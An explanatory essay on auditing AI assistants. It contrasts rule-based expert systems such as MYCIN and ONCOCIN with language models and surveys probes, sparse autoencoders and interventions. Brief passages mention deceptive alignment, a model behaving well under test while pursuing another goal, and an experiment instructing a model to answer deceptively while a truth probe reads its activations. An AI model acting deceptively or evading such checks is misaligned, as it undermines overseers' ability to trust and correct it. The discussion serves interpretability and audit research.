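# Auditing what AI assistants store and infer: rule-based and learned systems compared

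## Knowledge bases, trained networks and the questions an audit asks

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or gives advice. It needs knowledge, such as which medicines thin the blood, and a means of inference, which is a way to get from that knowledge to a conclusion about a particular case. An audit systematically examines what the assistant stores, what it infers, whether both are correct, and whether corrections take effect. How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on how engineers built the assistant.

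A rule-based assistant answers by applying explicitly written rules to stated facts. Such programs, known as expert systems, dominated the AI market in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024). The best-known early example is MYCIN, a medical adviser from the 1970s. A learned assistant answers using a network trained on data. Today's chat assistants are learned systems that run on language models, though some mix the two designs and look facts up in an outside store.

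### Rules, and the program that applies them

A rule-based assistant stores written facts and rules in a knowledge base. Facts are plain statements such as "the patient takes warfarin". A rule has an if-part, which lists conditions, and a then-part, which states what follows when all the conditions hold. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a case. Hila lists further parts, including a user interface and a module that explains conclusions, but an auditor starts with the knowledge base and the inference engine.

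Here is a toy knowledge base for a pharmacy counter, much too crude for real use:

- Rule 1: if the patient takes warfarin, then the patient takes a blood thinner.
- Rule 2: if the patient takes a blood thinner and wants a painkiller, then aspirin is unsuitable.
- Rule 3: if aspirin is unsuitable and the patient has no liver disease, then suggest paracetamol.

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, wants a painkiller and has no liver disease. A forward-chaining engine starts from these facts and derives what follows from them. On the first pass, it compares every rule with the facts. Only Rule 1 has all its conditions met, so the engine adds the fact that the patient takes a blood thinner. On the second pass, that fact completes the conditions of Rule 2, and the engine adds "aspirin is unsuitable". On the third pass, Rule 3 applies, and the engine adds "suggest paracetamol". The fourth pass yields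 nothing new, so the engine stops.

Backward chaining starts from a goal and works back to the facts. Here the goal is to establish whether the assistant should suggest paracetamol. The engine finds Rule 3, which would settle this and requires that aspirin is unsuitable and that the customer has no liver disease. The facts already show that the customer has no liver disease. To establish that aspirin is unsuitable, the engine uses Rule 2, which requires that the customer takes a blood thinner and wants a painkiller. Rule 1 establishes that the customer takes a blood thinner, because warfarin is among the facts. Every condition now holds, so the engine concludes that the assistant should suggest paracetamol. If the customer had not mentioned warfarin, the engine could have prompted the customer for that information on reaching Rule 1, which is why backward chaining suits a consultation.

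The three rules stayed the same between the two runs. An engineer can replace the first engine with the second and get the same recommendation. Either engine can also keep a trace, a record of the steps that led from inputs and stored knowledge to a conclusion. Here the trace would list Rules 1, 2 and 3 with the facts each one used.

The separation has a limit. With a fourth rule, "if the patient has a fever, suggest aspirin", the rules lead to both aspirin and paracetamol for a feverish customer on warfarin. An engine that stops at the first recommendation will give one or the other depending on the order in which it tries the rules, so the auditor has to read the engine as well.

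### How a language model answers

A language model has no such list. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software first splits the question into tokens and replaces each one with a long row of numbers called an embedding. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings.

The rows then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model that researchers often take apart, has 28 of them. Inside each layer, attention moves information between tokens. For every token it scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, turns the scores into shares between 0 and 1, and adds up information from those tokens in these proportions. In "the capital of France is", this lets the row for the last word pick up something from "France". A feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It contains thousands of artificial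 neurons, and in the simplest version each one computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's and b are numbers that training fixes, and f is a function that lets strong signals through and holds back weak ones. After the last layer the model turns the final token's row into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole thing again.

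An auditor has to distinguish between two sets of numbers in a network, the weights and the activations. Training fixes the weights (the w's and b's, and their counterparts in attention), and they are the same for every user and every question. The network computes the activations as it processes each input, so they change from one question to the next.

Weights usually start as random values. During training, backpropagation works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error in the predictions. An optimiser then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction, and the cycle repeats a huge number of times. No one types in facts at any stage. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

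Someone who opens the file of weights to look for "Paris is the capital of France" finds only several billion numbers. Many of these numbers contribute to any given answer, and each of them also contributes to many other answers. *KARLA* (2026) proposes having models query an external knowledge base because facts stored implicitly in the weights are hard to inspect, correct or selectively update.

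Researchers have made some progress in finding where models store facts. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which feed-forward blocks, particularly in the lower and middle layers, worked rather like a lookup table, with a pattern in the input calling up an associated output. But the location varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more to factual recall than feed-forward blocks did.

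Even a single model may not store a fact in one place. In a proper knowledge base, every query about the French capital reads the same entry. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether networks share this property. The study followed 230 facts through 105 saved stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and asked for each fact in six formats, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to verify. If one store served all the formats, a model that could already produce a fact in one format should also produce it in any other format it had mastered by then. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format.

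The same team then searched four finished models for small sets of neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) that supported one fact in one format. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by 8% at most. The search rewarded this specificity, so the result shows that separable sets exist but not how many other copies of a fact the network holds. The facts tested were also well known. Still, the result complicates auditing, because a model that passes a multiple-choice test on a fact may fail when a user asks about it directly.

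The inference engine is no easier to find. Every token passes through the same layers and weights, whether the question calls for a remembered capital or a chain of deductions. There is some evidence that recall and reasoning depend partly on different parts of a network. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports the effects of disabling the parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that responded more to one kind of question than the other. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%; disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. This is limited evidence, because the test had only 30 prompts of each kind, so a fall of 15% is four or five answers at most. The layers identified as reliably specialised in reasoning were also numbers 1, 2 and 18, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim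 that recall happens in early layers and reasoning in late ones.

Wang and colleagues treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum and caution that existing findings "do not imply a strict separation". Even if the two were cleanly split by layer, the network would not contain an engine that could be swapped out, because the later layers were trained to work with the particular numbers that the earlier layers produce.

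### Reading and changing activations

Since nobody can read the weights as statements, much of the research looks at activations instead. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a user's age group, from activations. Researchers run labelled texts through the model without changing its weights, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. Then they test the probe on texts it wasn't trained on.

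A feature is a direction or component in a network's activations that tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. Researchers talk about directions because a concept often shows up as a pattern across many neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to split activations into features. It rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. It isn't given a list of concepts in advance, so people have to work out afterwards what each entry stands for. Barez and colleagues list known problems with the method, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start.

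An intervention is a change to weights or activations, made to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Elhelo and colleagues used two common kinds: zeroing, which switches a component off, and patching, which copies activations from one run into another. For patching, they replaced "France" in the question with a meaningless placeholder, then inserted the activations of a few components from the run with the intact question. On the official-language facts, this restored between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder.

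Interventions matter because a successful probe shows only that a property can be recovered from the activations, not that the model uses it. Activations are computed from the input and retain much of its information, whether or not any later step depends on it. One partial safeguard is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it scores nearly as high on those, the probe's own capacity to learn explains the result. *Before the Choice* (2026) attributes such controls to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and cites a 2021 demonstration by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can score highly on properties the model does not need for its task.

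For a worked case, take the experiment by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively by answering "True" or "False", and used an existing linear probe that reads truth from its activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number of its own and adds up the results, which one can write as w·h. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features turns the activations h into an approximate sum of directions dᵢ, each with a strength fᵢ. The probe's score then splits up as well:

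w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

The size of w·dᵢ shows how sensitive the probe is to feature i. The team ranked the features by this size, and ranked them again by how sensitive the model's own answer was to each. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

The team then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features from the overlap of the two rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the team chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half. These results come from one small team and one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the order held across all five repeats.

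In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer from 73.9% of the runs in which the model had given a wrong one, so the information was present but the output did not reflect it. Conversely, a failed probe is only weak evidence that activations do not affect the output. In the image models that *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines, patching certain middle-layer activations changed how many objects the model counted, although probes found little information about the count in those activations.

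### What an auditor asks

An audit of either design comes down to four questions:

1. What does the system store?
2. What did it infer, and from what?
3. Is the result consistent, complete and correct?
4. Does a correction reach everything that depends on it?

An auditor can answer the first question for the pharmacy assistant by printing its knowledge base. With a trained network, the auditor has to ask questions and collect the answers, and the findings of Elhelo and colleagues suggest that the information obtained will vary with the wording of the questions.

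A trace answers the second question for a rule-based assistant. A chat assistant can produce a similar-looking chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. But this text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the process that produced the conclusion, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not. Interventions give firmer evidence, but they take a good deal of work for each inference.

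Consistency means that no two entries conflict, as the fever rule does with the warfarin rules. Completeness means that the rules cover every case. The toy rules never mention apixaban, another blood thinner, so a customer who takes it would get no warning about aspirin. A program can search a rule base for conflicts and some gaps, but it is unlikely to detect that a drug was never entered. Checking correctness requires someone who knows pharmacology, whichever design is under audit, because rules can be consistent and still be wrong about the drugs.

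Suppose the customer's record needs correcting because they stopped taking warfarin last year. Deleting the entry that says they take it is not enough if the engine has already added "aspirin is unsuitable" to its records. Some rule-based systems therefore log which conclusions rest on which facts, and withdraw them together. A network keeps no such log. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that training a model on an updated fact can leave it accepting both the old answer and the new one as correct. Removing a fact can also be incomplete. When Elhelo and colleagues zeroed the components behind facts about landmarks' locations, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it wrote out a chain of thought first.

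It also matters what the audit examines. An audit of the knowledge examines the store before any customer uses the system, and is the natural way to catch the missing apixaban rule. An audit of a single inference traces one answer back to its grounds. The trace for the warfarin customer has no errors, but it doesn't involve apixaban, so it doesn't reveal the missing rule. An audit of behaviour runs test cases and checks the outputs without examining the system's internals, so it exposes the gap only if the test cases include a patient on apixaban.

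Behavioural audits work on both designs, and they are often all an outsider can do with a chat assistant whose maker keeps the weights private. Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing a different goal. They also concede that it is unclear whether current methods for inspecting a model's internals can deal with such failures.

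## MYCIN: asking a rule-based medical adviser how it reached a conclusion

MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. A team at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the bacteria. The program therefore asked about the patient and the laboratory samples, used backward chaining to work out which organisms were likely, and recommended drugs to cover them. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers, with enough rules and dialogues for a reader to check some of MYCIN's reasoning by hand.

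MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in that collection, recounts how Edward Shortliffe, whose doctoral project was MYCIN, added a command called RULE that displayed the LISP code of the rule behind the program's current question. At its weekly meetings, the team realised that showing the rule in English would give a doctor a partial justification for the question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who was working on a kidney disease program at MIT, encouraged this work. Gorry argued that a program must identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that an expert can correct them.

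### Rules that a program can read

MYCIN could translate and search its rules because their authors used a very restricted language. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe a library of 60 primitives, the basic functions that make up every rule. The then-part of Rule 009, for example, looks like this:

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

Every primitive has a template that gives the meaning of each position. For CONCLUDE, the positions hold the object in question, the attribute, its value, the certainty of the if-part and the strength of the rule. MYCIN uses the template to print the line in English: there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria, a genus of bacteria. It can print a new rule made from the same primitives in the same way, so nobody has to write a separate translation for it.

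The templates also make the knowledge base searchable, so an auditor can find what the system stores on a topic. MYCIN finds every rule that can identify Neisseria by taking its stored list of rules that conclude something about identity and keeping those with NEISSERIA in the value position. When a user asked how it decided that an organism was a contaminant, it listed ten rules by number and offered to print any of them.

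The inference engine was less open to inspection. Scott and colleagues wrote a separate explanation routine for each type of question and built their own understanding of the engine into each one, rather than having the explanation program read the engine's code. If a programmer changed the engine without updating the routines, some explanations could become wrong even though no rule had changed.

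During a consultation, MYCIN also kept a record called the history tree. Each node represented a goal, such as identifying an organism, and recorded whether MYCIN had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. When a rule required a fact that MYCIN didn't have, the program added a new goal beneath the current one.

### The hospital question

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN restates this as a full question, so the doctor can check the interpretation, and then prints its current goal and the rule it is trying to use.

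MYCIN is using Rule 037 to find the category of the organism. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning it can grow with or without oxygen. The remaining condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that holds too, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gives weak evidence (.1) for another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

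When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and prints Rule 003, which shows that it needs the category to identify the organism. MYCIN has already established that the blood sample came from a sterile source. If the organism matches at least one member of the category on certain properties, Rule 003 gives strong evidence (.9) for each matching member as the organism's identity.

HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its support. MYCIN numbers the lines of its explanations, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how it established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). HOW 1.1 asks about the staining test, and MYCIN replies "You said so", with a reference to question 11. The staining result is the doctor's own observation rather than an inference, so if the doctor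 misread the stain, changing the rules won't fix the conclusion.

The accompanying drawing of the history tree seems to contain a mistake. It shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, which requires a gram-negative organism, but the organism in this case is gram-negative. The rule should have failed on its second condition, which requires a spherical organism. Someone probably made the mistake while preparing the figure. A reader can find it nearly fifty years later because both the rule and the facts of the case were published.

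Rule 037 changed over time. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe prints an older version that has no condition about hospitals and requires the organism to be aerobic, whereas the version in the dialogue requires it to be facultative. A trace that names Rule 037 is therefore useful only to an auditor who has the version of the knowledge base that produced the trace.

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, including about things MYCIN had not done. One user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN answered that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that the rule requires a spherical organism. It had already recorded the organism as a rod, so it never tried the rule. Another user asked why MYCIN hadn't used Rule 112. Using it would have made the reasoning circular. MYCIN was trying to establish the organism's identity, which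 required finding a similar earlier organism. That required knowing the organism's use of oxygen, which in turn required knowing its category. Rule 112 would have derived the category from the identity.

MYCIN gave its most useful answer for someone correcting a fact when asked how it had used the organism's relation to oxygen. Three rules had used the fact, five had failed because of it, and nine others would have used it but failed for other reasons. If that fact turned out to be wrong, a reviewer could start with these 17 rules to find conclusions that might change.

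Users could ask MYCIN only a limited range of questions. It recognised about 1,400 words and matched questions against about 50 patterns. It couldn't compare two organisms, so a user who wanted to know whether they had the same identity had to ask about each one and compare the answers.

### Calculating with certainty factors

MYCIN attached a number called a certainty factor to every conclusion. The factor ranged from −1 (the evidence disproved the conclusion) to +1 (the evidence proved it). Zero meant there was no evidence or the evidence for and against was balanced.

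When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN takes the lowest of their certainty factors. It then multiplies this by the strength of the rule, as Lacher, in *Stanford Certainty factor Algebra*, sets out:

certainty of conclusion = lowest certainty among the conditions × strength of rule

In the hospital case, Rule 027 gave a certainty of 0.8 that the organism was facultative. Suppose the other conditions of Rule 037 are certain, including the doctor's answer that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. The lowest certainty among the conditions is then 0.8. Rule 037 has a strength of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae, so the result is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For *Pseudomonas*, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

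MYCIN treats a condition of this kind as true only if its certainty is above 0.2, a threshold the team chose by experiment. This 0.08 alone would therefore not satisfy a rule that requires *Pseudomonas*.

An auditor can easily redo this arithmetic, but interpreting the numbers is harder. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter in the collection, describes how the team first tried to treat them as probabilities and gradually gave up on a purely probabilistic reading. Shortliffe writes that the certainties of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the identities of one organism, cannot add up to more than 1. Yet in a consultation that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN gives one organism a certainty of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*, and the certainties of its eight candidate identities add up to 2.51, so a doctor would have been mistaken to read 0.74 as a 74%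 chance. The method of combining evidence may have changed between the two descriptions.

The strengths of the rules are also difficult to check against data. Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the certainty factors in rules about causes generally combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A rule that looks too strong compared with hospital statistics may therefore be right for a rare, deadly disease. MYCIN stored only the resulting number, not how the expert arrived at it. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the method's limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

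### Repairing a rule with TEIRESIAS

Davis used MYCIN's traces to help experts make corrections in TEIRESIAS, the program he wrote for his doctoral thesis. An expert who disagreed with one of MYCIN's conclusions could follow it back to the faulty rule and repair it.

Suppose an expert reviewing the hospital case is sure that the organism does not belong to the Enterobacteriaceae. The trace leads the expert to Rule 037. Its conditions look right, but one depends on Rule 027, which classed the organism as facultative. If Rule 027 is missing a condition, the expert can add it and run the case again. Every later consultation will use the corrected rule, because MYCIN has no other copy of it.

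TEIRESIAS also gave some help with writing new rules, using rule models, which are automatically generated summaries of groups of similar rules. The model for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for instance, shows that most of the relevant rules mention the site of the sample, the staining test or the shape of the organism, and that the last two tend to appear together. If an expert writes a rule about *Pseudomonas* that mentions the staining test but not the shape, the program can point out the difference. This helps only when the existing rules are sound. If they all leave out the same important condition, the program won't flag a new rule that omits it too.

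An expert also has to notice a wrong conclusion before tracing it, and a fix for one case may cause an error in another. Researchers developed automatic checks of a whole rule set for ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system for cancer treatment.

### Ten meningitis cases

Tracing a recommendation shows which rules produced it, but not whether other specialists would agree with it, so the team tested MYCIN's advice separately. An earlier test on blood infections had given encouraging results, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed with each other about the best treatment. In 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported a blinded test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

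A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. They had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous cases, with no more than three viral ones. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five faculty specialists at Stanford, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a hospital resident and a medical student. All eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

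Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions, which were presented in random order and in a standard format. The specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

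| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
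| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group (p < 0.01). That doesn't show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. At most, the results show that it performed about as well as good specialists on these ten cases. The judges also disagreed with each other, so even an excellent prescriber would have struggled to score close to 100%.

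In all three cases where MYCIN's advice did not win over a majority of judges, it had recommended penicillin alone, for meningococcus, group B streptococcus and *Listeria*. In the first case, four judges also chose penicillin alone, while the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. In the other two, most judges chose a combination of drugs. A doctor who typed HOW in any of these cases would have seen valid steps leading to penicillin, but it took outside specialists to show that many of them would have been more cautious.

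The judges' ratings and the count of missed organisms need to be read together. In the actual treatment, the county hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They kept it small because each judge had to work through every complex history and rate 100 prescriptions. The test also began from written summaries, so it doesn't show how MYCIN would perform if a busy doctor entered some of the facts incorrectly at a terminal.

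### Reasons that the rules leave out

William Clancey, who had worked with Scott on the explanations, tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. His program GUIDON took medical students through cases and discussed the relevant rules with them. He expected students to understand the experts' rules and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. His 1983 article explains what was missing.

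His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN's rule contains the age limit and the prohibition but none of this reasoning, so the program could show a student the rule but couldn't explain why it was right. A doctor who knows the reason can also judge when to break the rule, such as when a child needs tetracycline for a life-threatening infection and stained teeth are the lesser harm.

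Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons so slowly that they clearly weren't using them in everyday practice. The programmers had therefore not simply overlooked the missing reasons. An expert can go straight from the child's age to the prohibition because the steps in between are the same for every patient.

Other knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. Rule 535 has five: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Their order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN tests them one at a time and stops when one fails, so the age condition prevents it from asking whether a small child drinks. That condition reflects an assumption about society, and nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the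 medical evidence. The earlier conditions make MYCIN establish the type of infection before it checks for alcoholism. Working from the general to the particular is a sensible strategy, but MYCIN couldn't explain it because no rule stated it.

The order of MYCIN's rules was often arbitrary. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroid treatment because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student who took this sequence as a lesson in diagnosis would have been misled. However, Shortliffe states that the order did not affect MYCIN's recommendations, since the program tried all the relevant rules rather than stopping at the first answer.

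Another of Clancey's examples shows the value and limits of a trace. MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the doctor answers no. MYCIN then uses Rule 343 to conclude that the patient is not immunosuppressed, and Rule 395 to conclude from this that the patient has not received steroids, each with a certainty of 1.0. It never asks about steroids directly. An auditor can see this shortcut in the trace and ask whether the doctor had the patient's medication in mind when answering the broader question, but the trace doesn't include a justification for the shortcut.

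Readable names could also be misleading. Over time, rule authors used MYCIN's "significance" attribute both for evidence of infection and for samples free of contamination. The recommendations could still be correct, so nothing forced anyone to separate the two meanings. The knowledge base also omitted some basic facts. Clancey points out that it never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful in that they cited the rules the program had applied. One can't assume the same when a language model explains its own answer. Clancey objected that a correct record of the steps does not justify them. He also credited the simple rule format with much of MYCIN's success, because it let the team build and test the program quickly and made the medical knowledge available for this sort of criticism.

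### Writing down strategy and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to investigate next. Structure is how the subject is organised, such as the division of meningitis into bacterial and viral forms. Support is the reason a rule holds, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.

Davis had already experimented with meta-rules, which are rules about the use of other rules. One, for pelvic abscesses, suggests trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention a different group of bacteria. It is based on the principle that a doctor should consider common causes first, but it doesn't include that principle, so it has the same gap as the medical rules.

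NEOMYCIN, which Clancey built by reorganising MYCIN's knowledge base, has more general meta-rules. One is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up the causes labelled as unusual in its medical knowledge and investigates them. The strategy is now written in a form that people can read, and the same rule works for other diseases. It also changes the questioning, so that NEOMYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host before it asks about a low white blood cell count, much as a physician would start with the broader question.

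To support his argument, Clancey wrote a demonstration program covering MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms into the lungs, and are also more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain.

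Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, described an experimental program that adjusted the detail of its explanations to the user. It stored chains of causes and rated each concept for complexity and importance. If a user with little expertise asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program answered that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. Where the chain stopped, the system's builders could attach a short written justification to a rule. Leaving out steps suits teaching, but an auditor would need the full chain, because a step omitted for a beginner might be the faulty one.

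Some of MYCIN's rules included a written justification and a reference to the medical literature. These notes help a reader, but a program cannot use them to decide when an exception is safe. Clancey reported that none of the systems he compared represented support knowledge, the justification for their rules, in a form they used in reasoning. NEOMYCIN made strategy more explicit, but it still couldn't work out that a dangerous infection might justify giving tetracycline to a child.

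A justification also has no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads to the drug's effect on bone, then to the molecules involved, and eventually to the theory of chemical bonds. Someone has to decide where to stop, based on what the reader already knows and needs to do.

The reorganisation required Clancey's team to spend many hours with the people who had written MYCIN's rules, finding out what individual conditions were for. An auditor who arrived after those people had left would have had a much harder time. Even after the reorganisation, some of the strategy remained implicit. NEOMYCIN compared alternatives at the same level, such as different kinds of meningitis, before it moved on to subtypes of any one of them. That preference came from the order of its meta-rules and was not stated in any of them.

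## ONCOCIN: checking a whole set of rules for conflicts and gaps

ONCOCIN's builders wanted to find faulty rules before a patient's case exposed them, which TEIRESIAS couldn't do for MYCIN. ONCOCIN advised doctors on chemotherapy for cancer patients in clinical trials. Each trial has a protocol, a document that sets out the drugs, doses and tests. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, reports that protocols often ran to 40 to 60 pages and that a major cancer centre might have 30 to 60 of them in use. Doctors in a busy clinic often relied on memory instead, so some patients received too much or too little treatment.

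In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that searches ONCOCIN's rules for faults without running a case. They argued that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors. A new expert system may also be unable to run any cases until its builders have entered most of the rules.

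ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's. They had no certainty factors, so a condition either held or didn't. Each rule also named a context, such as one drug within one combination of drugs, and the engine ignored the rule everywhere else. Finally, each rule was labeled "initial", "normal" or "default". The engine tried initial rules first, then normal ones, and used default rules only if nothing else had produced an answer. It stopped as soon as one rule succeeded.

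### Conflicts, redundancy, subsumption and missing rules

Suwa and colleagues defined four kinds of fault:

- **Conflict:** two rules succeed in the same situation but give different results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules succeed in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions. Whenever the stricter rule succeeds, the looser one does too.
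- **Missing rule:** a situation calls for a result, but no rule produces one.

The pharmacy rules from the opening section can illustrate subsumption. Under Rule 2, aspirin is unsuitable for anyone who takes a blood thinner and wants a painkiller. A new rule with the same conclusion for only such customers over 65 would add nothing, because Rule 2 already covers them.

Only a conflict is certain to be an error. In ONCOCIN, a redundant rule does no harm until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. In MYCIN, a redundant rule would have counted the same evidence twice and made the conclusion look too certain. An expert might write a stricter version of an existing rule on purpose, to add a little weight to the conclusion in a special case.

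The checker works like this:

1. Group the rules that determine the same quantity in the same context.
2. List every condition that any rule in the group uses.
3. Draw up a table with one row for each combination of conditions, and enter the rules that succeed in each row with their results.
4. Compare the rules within each row, and flag any row that has none.

### Eight rows for cytoxan

Suwa and colleagues demonstrate the checker on the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, within a drug combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the changes had caused errors. The rules use three conditions with two possible values each, so the table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

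| Row | Blood counts allow full dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rule and dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80: 250 | None |
| C2 | No | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67: both 250, reduced for low counts | Redundant |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | No | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| C4 | No | Yes | No | No rule | Missing |
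| C5 | Yes | No | Yes | 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | None |
| C6 | No | No | Yes | 600: as Rule 82; 69: the same, reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| C7 | Yes | No | No | 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | None |
| C8 | No | No | No | No rule | Missing |

Rule 76 requires only that the blood counts are good enough, so it could also succeed in rows C1 and C5, where it would give a different dose from Rules 80 and 82. The checker doesn't report a conflict there because Rule 76 is a default rule, which the engine tries only when no normal rule has succeeded.

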